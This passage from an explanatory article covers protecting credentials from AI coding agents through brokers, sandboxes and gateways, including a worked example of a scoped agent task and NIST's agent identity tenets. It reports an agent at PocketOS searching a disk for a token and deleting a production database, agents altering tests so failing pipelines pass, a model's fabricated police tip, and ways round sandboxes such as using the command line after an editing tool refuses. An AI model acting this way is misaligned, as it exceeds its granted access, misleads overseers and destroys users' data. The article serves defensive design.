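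A broker also has to identify the programs it serves, or any program on the laptop could send requests through it. Ganesan proposes that the program holding the keys run outside the agent's account or sandbox and serve only processes it started. Some operating systems make it hard to check reliably which program started a process. Malware already running outside the sandbox may still be able to use the broker or the keychain as the developer does.

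Some secrets have to be inside the sandbox. OpenAI's hosted agents need a key to connect a customer's environment, and code written by the agent can read that key. OpenAI limits the damage by restricting the key to connecting environments.

### What a sandbox closes off

A broker protects little if the agent can find other tokens on the same disk. Anthropic's deployment guide gives an example of a container that includes the project folder but not the developer's home directory, where tools keep saved logins and keys. The container has no network connection of its own, so all its traffic must go through a local channel to a proxy on the developer's machine. The proxy can check each destination against a list, add credentials and log the traffic.

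The project folder may contain secrets, for example in a `.env` file or package registry settings. Anthropic suggests copying only the source files into the container. At PocketOS, a sandbox would have hidden the founder's token only if its file was outside the folder given to the agent.

A sandbox's file and network limits depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out any secret it finds. An agent that can write anywhere on the disk can change a startup file, which may later run outside the sandbox with full network access.

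A list of allowed addresses doesn't stop the agent from sending data to an address on the list. If the list includes GitHub, the agent can still publish private code there. A proxy that checks only the name of the requested site can also miss domain fronting, in which a program names an allowed site but reaches a different one behind the same provider. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's compromise, which is to allow the destinations its developers normally need, block known unwanted ones, and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

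Sandboxes also differ in strength. Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let a program escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel and is harder to escape if it is set up well. Firecracker, a small virtual machine, can start in under 125 milliseconds, so the extra protection doesn't have to cause a long wait.

### Terok

Terok, an open-source environment that Vyskočil and colleagues described in August 2026, combines a sandbox with a broker. They want agents to work for long periods without approval prompts, because they expect most developers to end up choosing "allow all" anyway. At first they thought a container would be enough, but they soon added three more protections.

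Each task runs in its own container. A firewall blocks outgoing connections that aren't on the task's list and prompts the developer about new destinations through desktop notifications. A broker on the host adds the keys for the language model and other services, and can encrypt those keys using the laptop's security chip.

The remaining protection, the git gateway, is the most unusual. Before a task starts, Terok makes a separate copy of the project's repository on the developer's machine. The agent can commit, merge and push to this copy freely, but it can't reach the shared repository on GitHub. The developer reviews the changes and forwards the good ones to GitHub. This takes less attention than approving every command, though Vyskočil and colleagues acknowledge that a deliberately hidden back door would be hard to spot.

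This arrangement would probably have prevented the GitHub leak. The agent would have had a copy of only one repository, and a person would have looked at anything it wrote before it became public. But the gateway doesn't yet handle issues and pull requests. A developer who needs those might also connect GitHub's MCP server, and if that server used a broad token, the agent could again reach the private repositories.

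Terok offers no protection if an attacker controls the laptop, its operating system or the container software. It also can't stop the model's provider from reading the code it receives or sending harmful commands to the agent. Vyskočil and colleagues present a working design but no test of how well it resists attacks.

### The sandboxes built into coding agents

Many developers already have some of these protections. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent systems, found in July that five, including Aider, OpenCode and Mistral Vibe, had no built-in isolation. OpenAI's Codex had the most developed sandbox, but its read-only mode still lets the agent read files across the whole disk, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Filesystem Security* (2026). OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's default settings.

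| Agent | Built-in sandbox | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off by default. When on, it limits where shell commands can write and which addresses they can reach | Commands can read most of the disk, including credential files. File tools and local MCP servers run outside it |
| Codex | On by default. Commands can write only in the project and temporary folders and have no network access | Files elsewhere can be readable. MCP servers follow separate rules |
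| Gemini CLI | Available on the main operating systems. It also removes environment variables that look like credentials | A secret in a variable with an ordinary name may get through |
| Aider, OpenCode, Mistral Vibe | None | Whatever the developer's account can reach |

Turning on Claude Code's sandbox therefore doesn't hide a pasted token. A command inside the sandbox can still print the token from a configuration file unless the developer has blocked that file, and Anthropic supplies no list of credential files to block. Codex users can block whole groups of files, such as every file ending in `.env`, with the permission profiles described in OpenAI's *Permissions*.

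Claude Code can also give commands a placeholder and insert the real token only in requests to chosen addresses. This relies on an experimental setting that decrypts traffic. The developer can supply a pattern that identifies the secret within a file. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux leaves the real file readable by default. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the whole file, so a tool that needs it to sign in stops working.

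A rule that covers only one of an agent's tools may leave the same action possible through another. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and found that a file change the editing tool refused could still be made through the command line. Claude Code also has a deliberate way out of its sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to rerun it outside. Depending on the mode, the user or a classifier decides, or the command runs without a prompt. Developers can disable reruns outside the sandbox.

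When all of Claude Code runs in a container, its file tools and MCP servers run in the same container, so the agent may be able to read any real token an MCP server holds. That server should run outside the container or send its requests through a broker.

For some tasks, a simpler solution is to remove the secrets before the agent starts. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex does this, making secrets available while it installs a project's packages. This suits an agent that needs a private package but doesn't need to contact the registry again.

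### A broker stops theft but not misuse

A broker that checks only a request's destination adds the real token to harmful requests as well as useful ones. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding their broker, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The score for leaking a credential to the wrong address fell from 20 to 4, while the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are a vendor's own judgements, not measurements, but the difference makes sense because a broker doesn't change what the token permits.

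A broker could sometimes make misuse easier. The agent at PocketOS had to search the disk for a token before it could delete the database. If the founder had put that token in a broker that authenticated every request to Railway, the agent could have sent the delete command without searching. In the GitHub demonstration, every request went to GitHub, so a destination check would have allowed them all.

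*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a stricter broker for agents in healthcare. The broker runs in a separate container beside each agent and limits where the agent can send requests, how many it can send and how large they can be. These limits can slow an agent that is copying a large database to an outsider, but they would still allow one short command to delete the database.

A gateway also examines the operation. For an agent summarising one repository's issues, its policy might be:

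```
allow  GET  api.github.com/repos/example-org/shop/issues
allow  GET  api.github.com/repos/example-org/shop/issues/*
deny everything else
```

The gateway would refuse to open a pull request or read another repository, even if the token behind it permitted both. A gateway is especially useful with services that offer only broad tokens. Railway couldn't issue a token for managing domains without also granting access to volumes, but a gateway in front of Railway could allow only the domain commands.

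Someone still has to write the policy, or have a system such as Progent derive it from the task. The gateway must also be built to recognise each service's operations, and the address alone is often not enough to identify them. GitHub's GraphQL interface, for example, uses the same address for reading and changing data, so the gateway has to inspect the body of the request.

Two designs from 2026 show how a gateway might work on a laptop. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that gives the agent permission to take narrowly defined actions instead of giving it a key. A local broker accepts only requests in a set form, checks them against a policy and keeps a tamper-evident log. In Ganesan's design, a person uses a passkey to sign a statement of the actions the agent may take at each service. A separate program checks every action against that statement, asks the person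 again about the riskiest ones, and records what it allowed and refused. Ganesan has not yet built the full system.

Ganesan also objects that the secret in an ordinary vault or broker is still a bearer token, so a copy that escapes works anywhere.

### Many secrets in one place

A broker that serves many agents holds many secrets, which makes it an attractive target. In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens from Drift, a website chat product owned by Salesloft, and used them to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies that had connected Drift to those accounts. Hosted AI platforms carry a similar risk. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, which disclosed in mid-2024 that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets customers had stored for their applications, and advised those affected to replace their credentials.

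Attackers can also target the software that holds the secrets. LiteLLM, which Anthropic's deployment guide lists among the programs that can serve as a broker, passes requests from applications to language models and can add the keys on the way. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM's supply chain. Vyskočil and colleagues cite this as an attempt to steal the keys that agents use for their language models. A company that had installed LiteLLM to protect its keys could have lost them in the attack.

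The objection that a broker collects secrets in one place is much weaker when the broker serves only one developer. That developer's secrets are already together on one laptop, where many programs can read them. Moving them into a broker on the same laptop puts them out of reach of the agent and the packages it installs.

Moving tokens to a shared broker can make thefts less frequent but larger. In an invented example, 200 developers have ten tokens each, and a thief has a 2% chance each year of copying the tokens from any one laptop. The company can expect to lose 200 × 0.02 × 10 = 40 tokens a year, usually a few laptops' worth at a time. If it moves all 2,000 tokens to a broker with a 1% yearly chance of a break-in, the expected loss falls to 20 tokens a year, but a single break-in exposes all 2,000. This calculation leaves out the damage a thief could do by sending requests through the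 broker from an infected laptop.

After a theft, a company with a shared broker knows which tokens the broker held, can replace them all from one place, and has a log of the requests the broker handled. But the log won't include what a thief does with a stolen token outside the broker, so the company also needs the services' own records.

The company can also make the broker's collection less valuable to an attacker by storing narrow, short-lived tokens, tied to the broker's hardware where services support that. Separate brokers for separate teams would limit how many tokens one break-in exposes. The broker's software should have few dependencies, and the company should test updates before installing them, since a malicious update could read every secret the broker holds.

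## A replacement architecture, followed through one task

In this invented example, Maya asks her coding agent to fix the failing build of her company's private repository, `example-org/shop`, and then comment on ticket 318 in the company's issue tracker. The company combines a sandbox, a gateway, a separate identity for the agent and short-lived tokens, instead of having Maya paste a personal access token for each service into a file.

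The agent works in a sandbox that contains a copy of the repository but not Maya's home directory. A gateway on one of the company's servers holds the credentials, and the agent never receives a token for either service. The gateway checks each request against a policy and keeps a log.

### From sign-in to expiry

The example uses GitHub App installation tokens for the code. It assumes that the tracker supports Cross App Access and records the agent as well as Maya.

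| Step | Credential | Holder | Scope | Lifetime | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 Maya signs in | Sign-in session | Maya's browser | Shows the gateway who she is | 8 hours | Identity provider: Maya, her laptop, the time |
| 9:05 The sandbox starts | Identity of `coding-agent-7` | The program that runs the sandbox, outside it | Sending requests to the gateway for this task | Until the task ends, at most 1 hour | Gateway: Maya's request, the approved plan, the agent's software |
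| 9:06 The agent reads the code and the build's errors | GitHub App token | Gateway | Reading code and build results in `shop` | 1 hour, unless revoked | GitHub: the app. Gateway: the agent and Maya |
| 9:06 The agent reads the ticket | Tracker token naming Maya and the agent | Gateway | Reading tickets and writing comments | 10 minutes | Tracker: the agent, for Maya |
| 9:40 The gateway pushes the repair | Another GitHub App token | Gateway | Writing code and opening pull requests in `shop` | Revoked after a minute | GitHub: the app. Gateway: the agent and Maya |
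| 9:42 The gateway posts the comment | A new tracker token | Gateway | As at 9:06 | 10 minutes | Tracker: the agent, for Maya |
| 9:50 Maya merges the repair | Her own GitHub session | Maya's browser | Her own permissions | Set by GitHub | GitHub: Maya |

Before the sandbox starts, a model drafts the policy from Maya's request, and she approves it as a plan. The agent may read the code and build results in `shop`, propose changes on one new branch, open one pull request, read ticket 318 and post one comment on it. The tracker's scopes cover every ticket Maya can see, so the gateway has to enforce the one-ticket limit.

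The policy doesn't let the agent change the files that define the build pipeline, even though its task is to repair a build. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies related to programming by plain-language request, warns that an agent told to make a failing pipeline pass may disable tests or remove security scans. It cites evidence that leading models often alter tests they can't pass legitimately. GitHub requires a separate permission for changes to its workflow files, and the gateway doesn't request it. That permission doesn't cover tests, which are ordinary code, and the agent may have good reason to change some, so the gateway lists every altered test at the top of the pull request.

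The repair may also need a new package. Jha and colleagues describe how a model can invent a package name that an attacker has already registered. If the agent installs the package, the attacker's script runs with the agent's access to files, the network and credentials. In Maya's sandbox, the script would find one repository and no tokens for other services. It could still send requests through the gateway, which can't distinguish the script's requests from the agent's, but the policy would limit the damage to a bad branch or a misleading comment.

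When the agent finishes, the gateway takes the changes from the sandbox, checks which files they affect and pushes them to the new branch. GitHub's permission to write code covers every branch that no rule restricts, so the production branch also has a protection rule in case the gateway fails.

Meta's Rule of Two requires a person to supervise the agent because it reads strangers' text, sees private code and can send text out. Many more people can read the ticket than the repository, so the agent's comment on the ticket could easily leak private code. Maya reads the comment before the gateway posts it, and reviews the pull request before she merges it.

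At 9:45 the gateway revokes the remaining tokens and deletes the sandbox. If the gateway had crashed at 9:41, before revoking anything, the token for reading code would have expired at 10:06 and the one for writing at 10:40.

The company still has a long-lived secret, the GitHub App's private key, which the gateway uses to sign its requests for GitHub tokens. This one key replaces many tokens on laptops, but it has no expiry date and works for every repository where the company has installed the app. The company should keep the key in hardware that can sign with it but doesn't allow it to be exported, and install the app only on repositories where agents need it.

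### When the agent asks for more

At 9:19 the agent traces the failure to a function that someone renamed in another private repository, `payments-lib`. It needs to read that code, which wasn't in the plan.

1. The agent tries to read `payments-lib`, and the gateway refuses.
2. The agent requests read access and gives a reason.
3. The gateway checks that Maya may read the repository and that the company hasn't closed it to agents.
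4. Maya gets a prompt on her phone, where the agent can't press the button. It names the repository, the operation and a 15-minute limit, and warns that the session can post to a widely read ticket. The agent's reason appears separately, marked as the agent's own words.
5. Maya approves, and the gateway obtains a token that can only read `payments-lib`. GitHub issues it for an hour, but the gateway revokes it after 15 minutes.

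The gateway's log then contains:

```
09:19  coding-agent-7 for maya  read payments-lib            refused
09:21  maya                     read payments-lib, to 09:36  approved
09:22  coding-agent-7 for maya  read payments-lib            allowed
09:37  coding-agent-7 for maya  read payments-lib            refused
```

A full entry would contain everything Surapani and colleagues use to describe a tool call: the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, its target and arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and evidence of where the instruction came from. The last is the hardest to supply, because a model may combine Maya's request with an error message and a stranger's documentation before it acts.

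Maya can approve some requests herself, but a request to change the pipeline goes to a colleague, because she may be under pressure to get the build working and might accept a weaker check. Jha and colleagues report that current platforms tend to treat a developer's instructions as authoritative. They describe a fixed policy that can overrule unsafe instructions as an open research problem.

An agent can also ask the user for a secret directly. The Model Context Protocol has a feature called elicitation for requesting more information during a task, and NIST warns that someone could use it to collect passwords. Under the protocol, developers are not supposed to use it for sensitive information. If Maya typed her GitHub password into such a form, the agent might be able to sign in as her and bypass the limits on `coding-agent-7`.

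### Stopping the agent halfway

Suppose the company learns at 9:30 that a package the agent has installed is malicious. Cutting off access takes four steps:

1. The gateway refuses all further requests from `coding-agent-7`.
2. It revokes the GitHub tokens. If the tracker can't revoke its token, that token may work for up to ten more minutes, but only the gateway has a copy.
3. The identity provider disables the agent's identity, so it can't obtain new tokens. Maya's own sign-in keeps working.
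4. The program that runs the sandbox freezes it and keeps its disk for investigators.

None of this takes back what the agent has already read. Parts of the private code have gone to the model's provider, and any request that GitHub accepted just before will still finish. The gateway's log shows which files the agent opened, so the company can at least work out what may have leaked.

A company can also automate part of this. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* recommends reducing or revoking an agent's privileges when its behaviour changes materially. For example, the gateway might withdraw write permission after several refused requests in a minute. This rule will sometimes stop an agent that has only made mistakes, but restarting a 45-minute task is a minor inconvenience.

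Many companies can't yet do even the manual version, according to a survey by the security company Kiteworks. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* (2026) cites the survey's finding that 60% of organisations couldn't quickly terminate a misbehaving agent and 55% couldn't isolate AI systems from their wider network. Zuplo, which itself sells software for controlling agents' access, cautions that these are a vendor's figures.

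Investigators should start with records the agent couldn't change. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that the receiving service's log is independent evidence, while an agent's account of its own actions is only a claim.

### NIST's tenets and three measures from a survey

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a post NIST published on 27 October, sets out ten principles for systems like this one. Booth wrote it with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. The left column below follows Biometric Update's summary of what the ten principles together require.

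| What the tenets require | In Maya's session | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| An accountable identity for each agent, traceable to whoever launched it | The tracker records Maya and the agent. GitHub records only the app | A dependable way to vouch for one agent on a laptop, and delegation that GitHub's own log records |
| Minimal, temporary and revocable access | Separate tokens for reading and writing, revoked early | A proven way to derive permissions from a request, and one revocation that reaches every service |
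| People involved when the stakes rise | Maya approves the plan, the extra repository, the comment and the repair | Evidence that people still read the prompts after months of this |
| What an agent may do kept separate from what it decides to try | The gateway applies fixed rules outside the model | Rules that assess a whole series of requests |
| A tamper-evident record the agent can't alter | The gateway and the services keep the logs | An agreed way to join those logs |

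Organisations are supposed to apply the tenets according to risk, so an agent that only reads public code needs less control than Maya's. The tenets also depend on each other. For example, according to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policy and fixed access decisions.

Jha and colleagues recommend three measures for limiting agents' authority, and Maya's session follows them only in part:

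- **Permissions derived from the task.** Fixing a failing test shouldn't also let an agent change the pipeline. Maya's policy makes this distinction, but a model drafted it and may draft the next one badly.
- **Checks on everything the agent does while it runs.** These should cover network access, tokens for remote services, and the delay between approving a command and running it. If Maya approves a script and a package changes it before it runs, her approval covered something else. The gateway can't see this happen inside the sandbox.
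- **Short-lived credentials for each operation, supplied by a separate service.** The gateway obtains a fresh token for the push, but it uses one reading token for most of the session.

According to the survey, nobody has tested whether existing runtime checks and methods for separating trusted from untrusted text work in software repositories. Repositories are a difficult setting for them because genuine documentation is full of commands an agent ought to follow.

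The largest gap is in handling requests that are harmless separately but harmful together. Surapani and colleagues name limiting how such requests add up as one of two main unresolved problems, along with enforcement while the agent runs. A system could label private data and block it from leaving, but Jha and colleagues point out that labels can disappear when a model paraphrases or combines what it has read. Treating everything the model writes as private would be safer, but then Maya's agent could hardly comment on the ticket.

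Vendors have begun to sell parts of the design. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* (2026), a directory of 16 tools, reports that since 6 October Aembit has offered each employee's personal agents their own identities, short-lived credentials and separate revocation. It also lists a BeyondTrust product that distinguishes an agent's actions on a laptop from the user's. The directory's entries are checked against vendors' websites and other public sources, but its own lab tests of both products are marked as pending.

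Standards may take longer. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo says in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) that standards are normally much more mature when the agency starts a project like this. Most respondents to NIST want to adapt existing standards, while a smaller group wants something new. NIST plans to demonstrate agent identity in a software development setting and publish a practice guide with working examples. This work may answer some of the questions in the right-hand column.

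### What only the service can provide

A gateway can restrict the requests that pass through it, but not those a thief sends with a token copied from elsewhere. Some protections therefore have to come from GitHub, the issue tracker or the cloud host:

- **Fine scopes.** Customers should be able to separate reading from writing, and routine changes from deletion, for each resource.
- **Expiry.** Every token should have an end date by default. A customer can write a script that revokes old tokens, but it won't find a token nobody recorded.
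- **Delayed deletion.** The service should keep deleted data for a few days and notify a person. The token that requested the deletion must not be able to shorten the delay or empty the bin.
- **Backups beyond the token's reach.** No token that can delete the live data should also be able to delete its backups.

Customers can partly protect themselves by copying their data to another provider, and after the PocketOS incident it would be rash not to. But such a copy may be a day old, and somebody has to test that it can be restored. The original service can usually keep more recent copies at less cost.

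Some people need data deleted immediately, for example after publishing a password or someone's medical records. A service can still offer immediate deletion, but it should require a person to sign in and confirm the request rather than accept an ordinary API token.

Services should also keep detailed logs long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. In the TechRadar piece, Mitiga's co-founder notes that a fabricated tip from one of Anthropic's models to Philadelphia's police went undetected for 72 days. If a service kept logs for only 30 days, a customer would have lost the evidence by then unless they had copied the logs elsewhere.

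### What a small team can do now

A team of three with no identity provider probably won't build a gateway. It can still remove much of the risk with the steps below, listed roughly from most to least benefit for the effort.

1. **Remove unused tokens.** Look through each service's list of tokens and revoke any that nobody recognises or uses. Deleting the file isn't enough. Include the logins saved by command-line tools.
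2. **Set expiry dates.** A 90-day token gives a thief 45 days on average. Replacing it four times a year is a small chore, and each replacement is a chance to ask whether the agent still needs it.
3. **Use fine-grained tokens.** For a repair like Maya's, the token needs to cover one repository, with permission to read build results, change code and open pull requests. It doesn't need permission to change workflow files.
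4. **Create a separate low-permission account.** The agent's work then appears under its own name, and the team can suspend the account without locking anyone out. On GitHub the account should be a member of the organisation, because fine-grained tokens don't work for outside collaborators. Some services charge for each extra account.
5. **Keep production credentials off the laptop.** Let a build server deploy the software after a person has approved the change. This takes the most work, because the team has to find every script that connects to production from a developer's machine.

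The order assumes an ordinary starting point. A team whose laptops can already delete its customers' database should start with the last step.

These steps don't hide the token from the agent, and an agent running under the developer's account can still use the developer's own logins. Running the agent in a container that holds only the project folder and the agent's token removes most of its access to those logins.

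### On the laptop or in the cloud

Maya's sandbox could run on her laptop or on a remote machine. NIST reports that many people expect cloud machines to be safer, because they can use hardware to prove what is running and keep workloads apart. Local agents also make it harder for a company to keep one register of agent identities and encourage people to store tokens in files.

The stronger argument for the cloud is that a new machine contains little else worth stealing. Jha and colleagues mention a compromised package that started the AI coding assistants already installed on developers' machines and used them to search for secrets. On a machine created an hour earlier for one repository, the same search would find very little. Malware on Maya's laptop also couldn't read the remote agent's memory or files.

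However, cloud agents tend to work with less supervision. Jha and colleagues define six levels of autonomy by what a person still approves, and the same agent may be at level 2 when a developer accepts each change but at level 4 when it runs unattended in the cloud. They judge that every threat in their survey can reach production at level 4. Maya is also more likely to notice an agent doing something odd in a window on her screen than on a server she checks at lunchtime.

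The laptop also remains a risk after the agent moves to a cloud machine, because Maya still starts tasks from it and a thief with her browser session might start an agent of their own. Cloud machines cost money, need a connection, and are poorly suited to some work, such as testing an app on a phone plugged into the laptop. NIST expects local agents to remain in use and recommends restricting them with a hardened harness or a sandbox.

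Where the agent runs seems to matter less than which credentials it can reach. Running it on a remote machine adds little protection if the developer copies a whole home directory there, and a virtual machine on the laptop without that directory provides much of the protection a remote machine would. The cloud is probably the better choice for long unattended jobs, provided a person reviews the result before it reaches production. A good local sandbox may be enough for an hour of supervised work.

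### When the friction costs more than it saves

Some developers can reasonably decide that the full architecture isn't worth the trouble. To compare the options using invented numbers, suppose a developer's time is worth $100 an hour and the chance of a serious incident without any protection is 1% a year. Suppose also that the small-team steps take two hours a year and prevent half of these incidents, while the full architecture takes ten hours and prevents 80%.

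| | Extra cost per year | Extra reduction in yearly risk | Worthwhile if an incident costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-team steps | $200 | 0.5 percentage points | $40,000 |
| Full architecture, after those steps | $800 | 0.3 percentage points | About $267,000 |

On these assumptions, someone who maintains a free game in a public repository shouldn't build a gateway. Even the full set of small-team steps looks too expensive, although revoking old tokens takes only minutes. A company that holds its customers' bookings could easily lose more than $267,000, and it can spread the cost of one gateway over all its developers.

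The calculation leaves out losses to other people, such as the car rental companies in the PocketOS case, so a developer who relies on it will protect other people's data too little.

Friction can also make a system less safe. If Maya has to wait a day for access to `payments-lib`, she may paste in a token of her own, and the company will wrongly believe the gateway protects that repository. Jha and colleagues call for studies of whether stricter oversight preserves productivity and whether developers find ways around it.

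In a comment on NIST's post, someone from the open-source project Atsign argues that people adopt bad credential habits because those habits are the quickest way to get an agent working "on a Friday afternoon", and that guidance won't change this. A company could test its own system by timing how long a new developer takes to connect an agent to one repository through the gateway. If pasting a token is still quicker, some developers will probably keep doing it.
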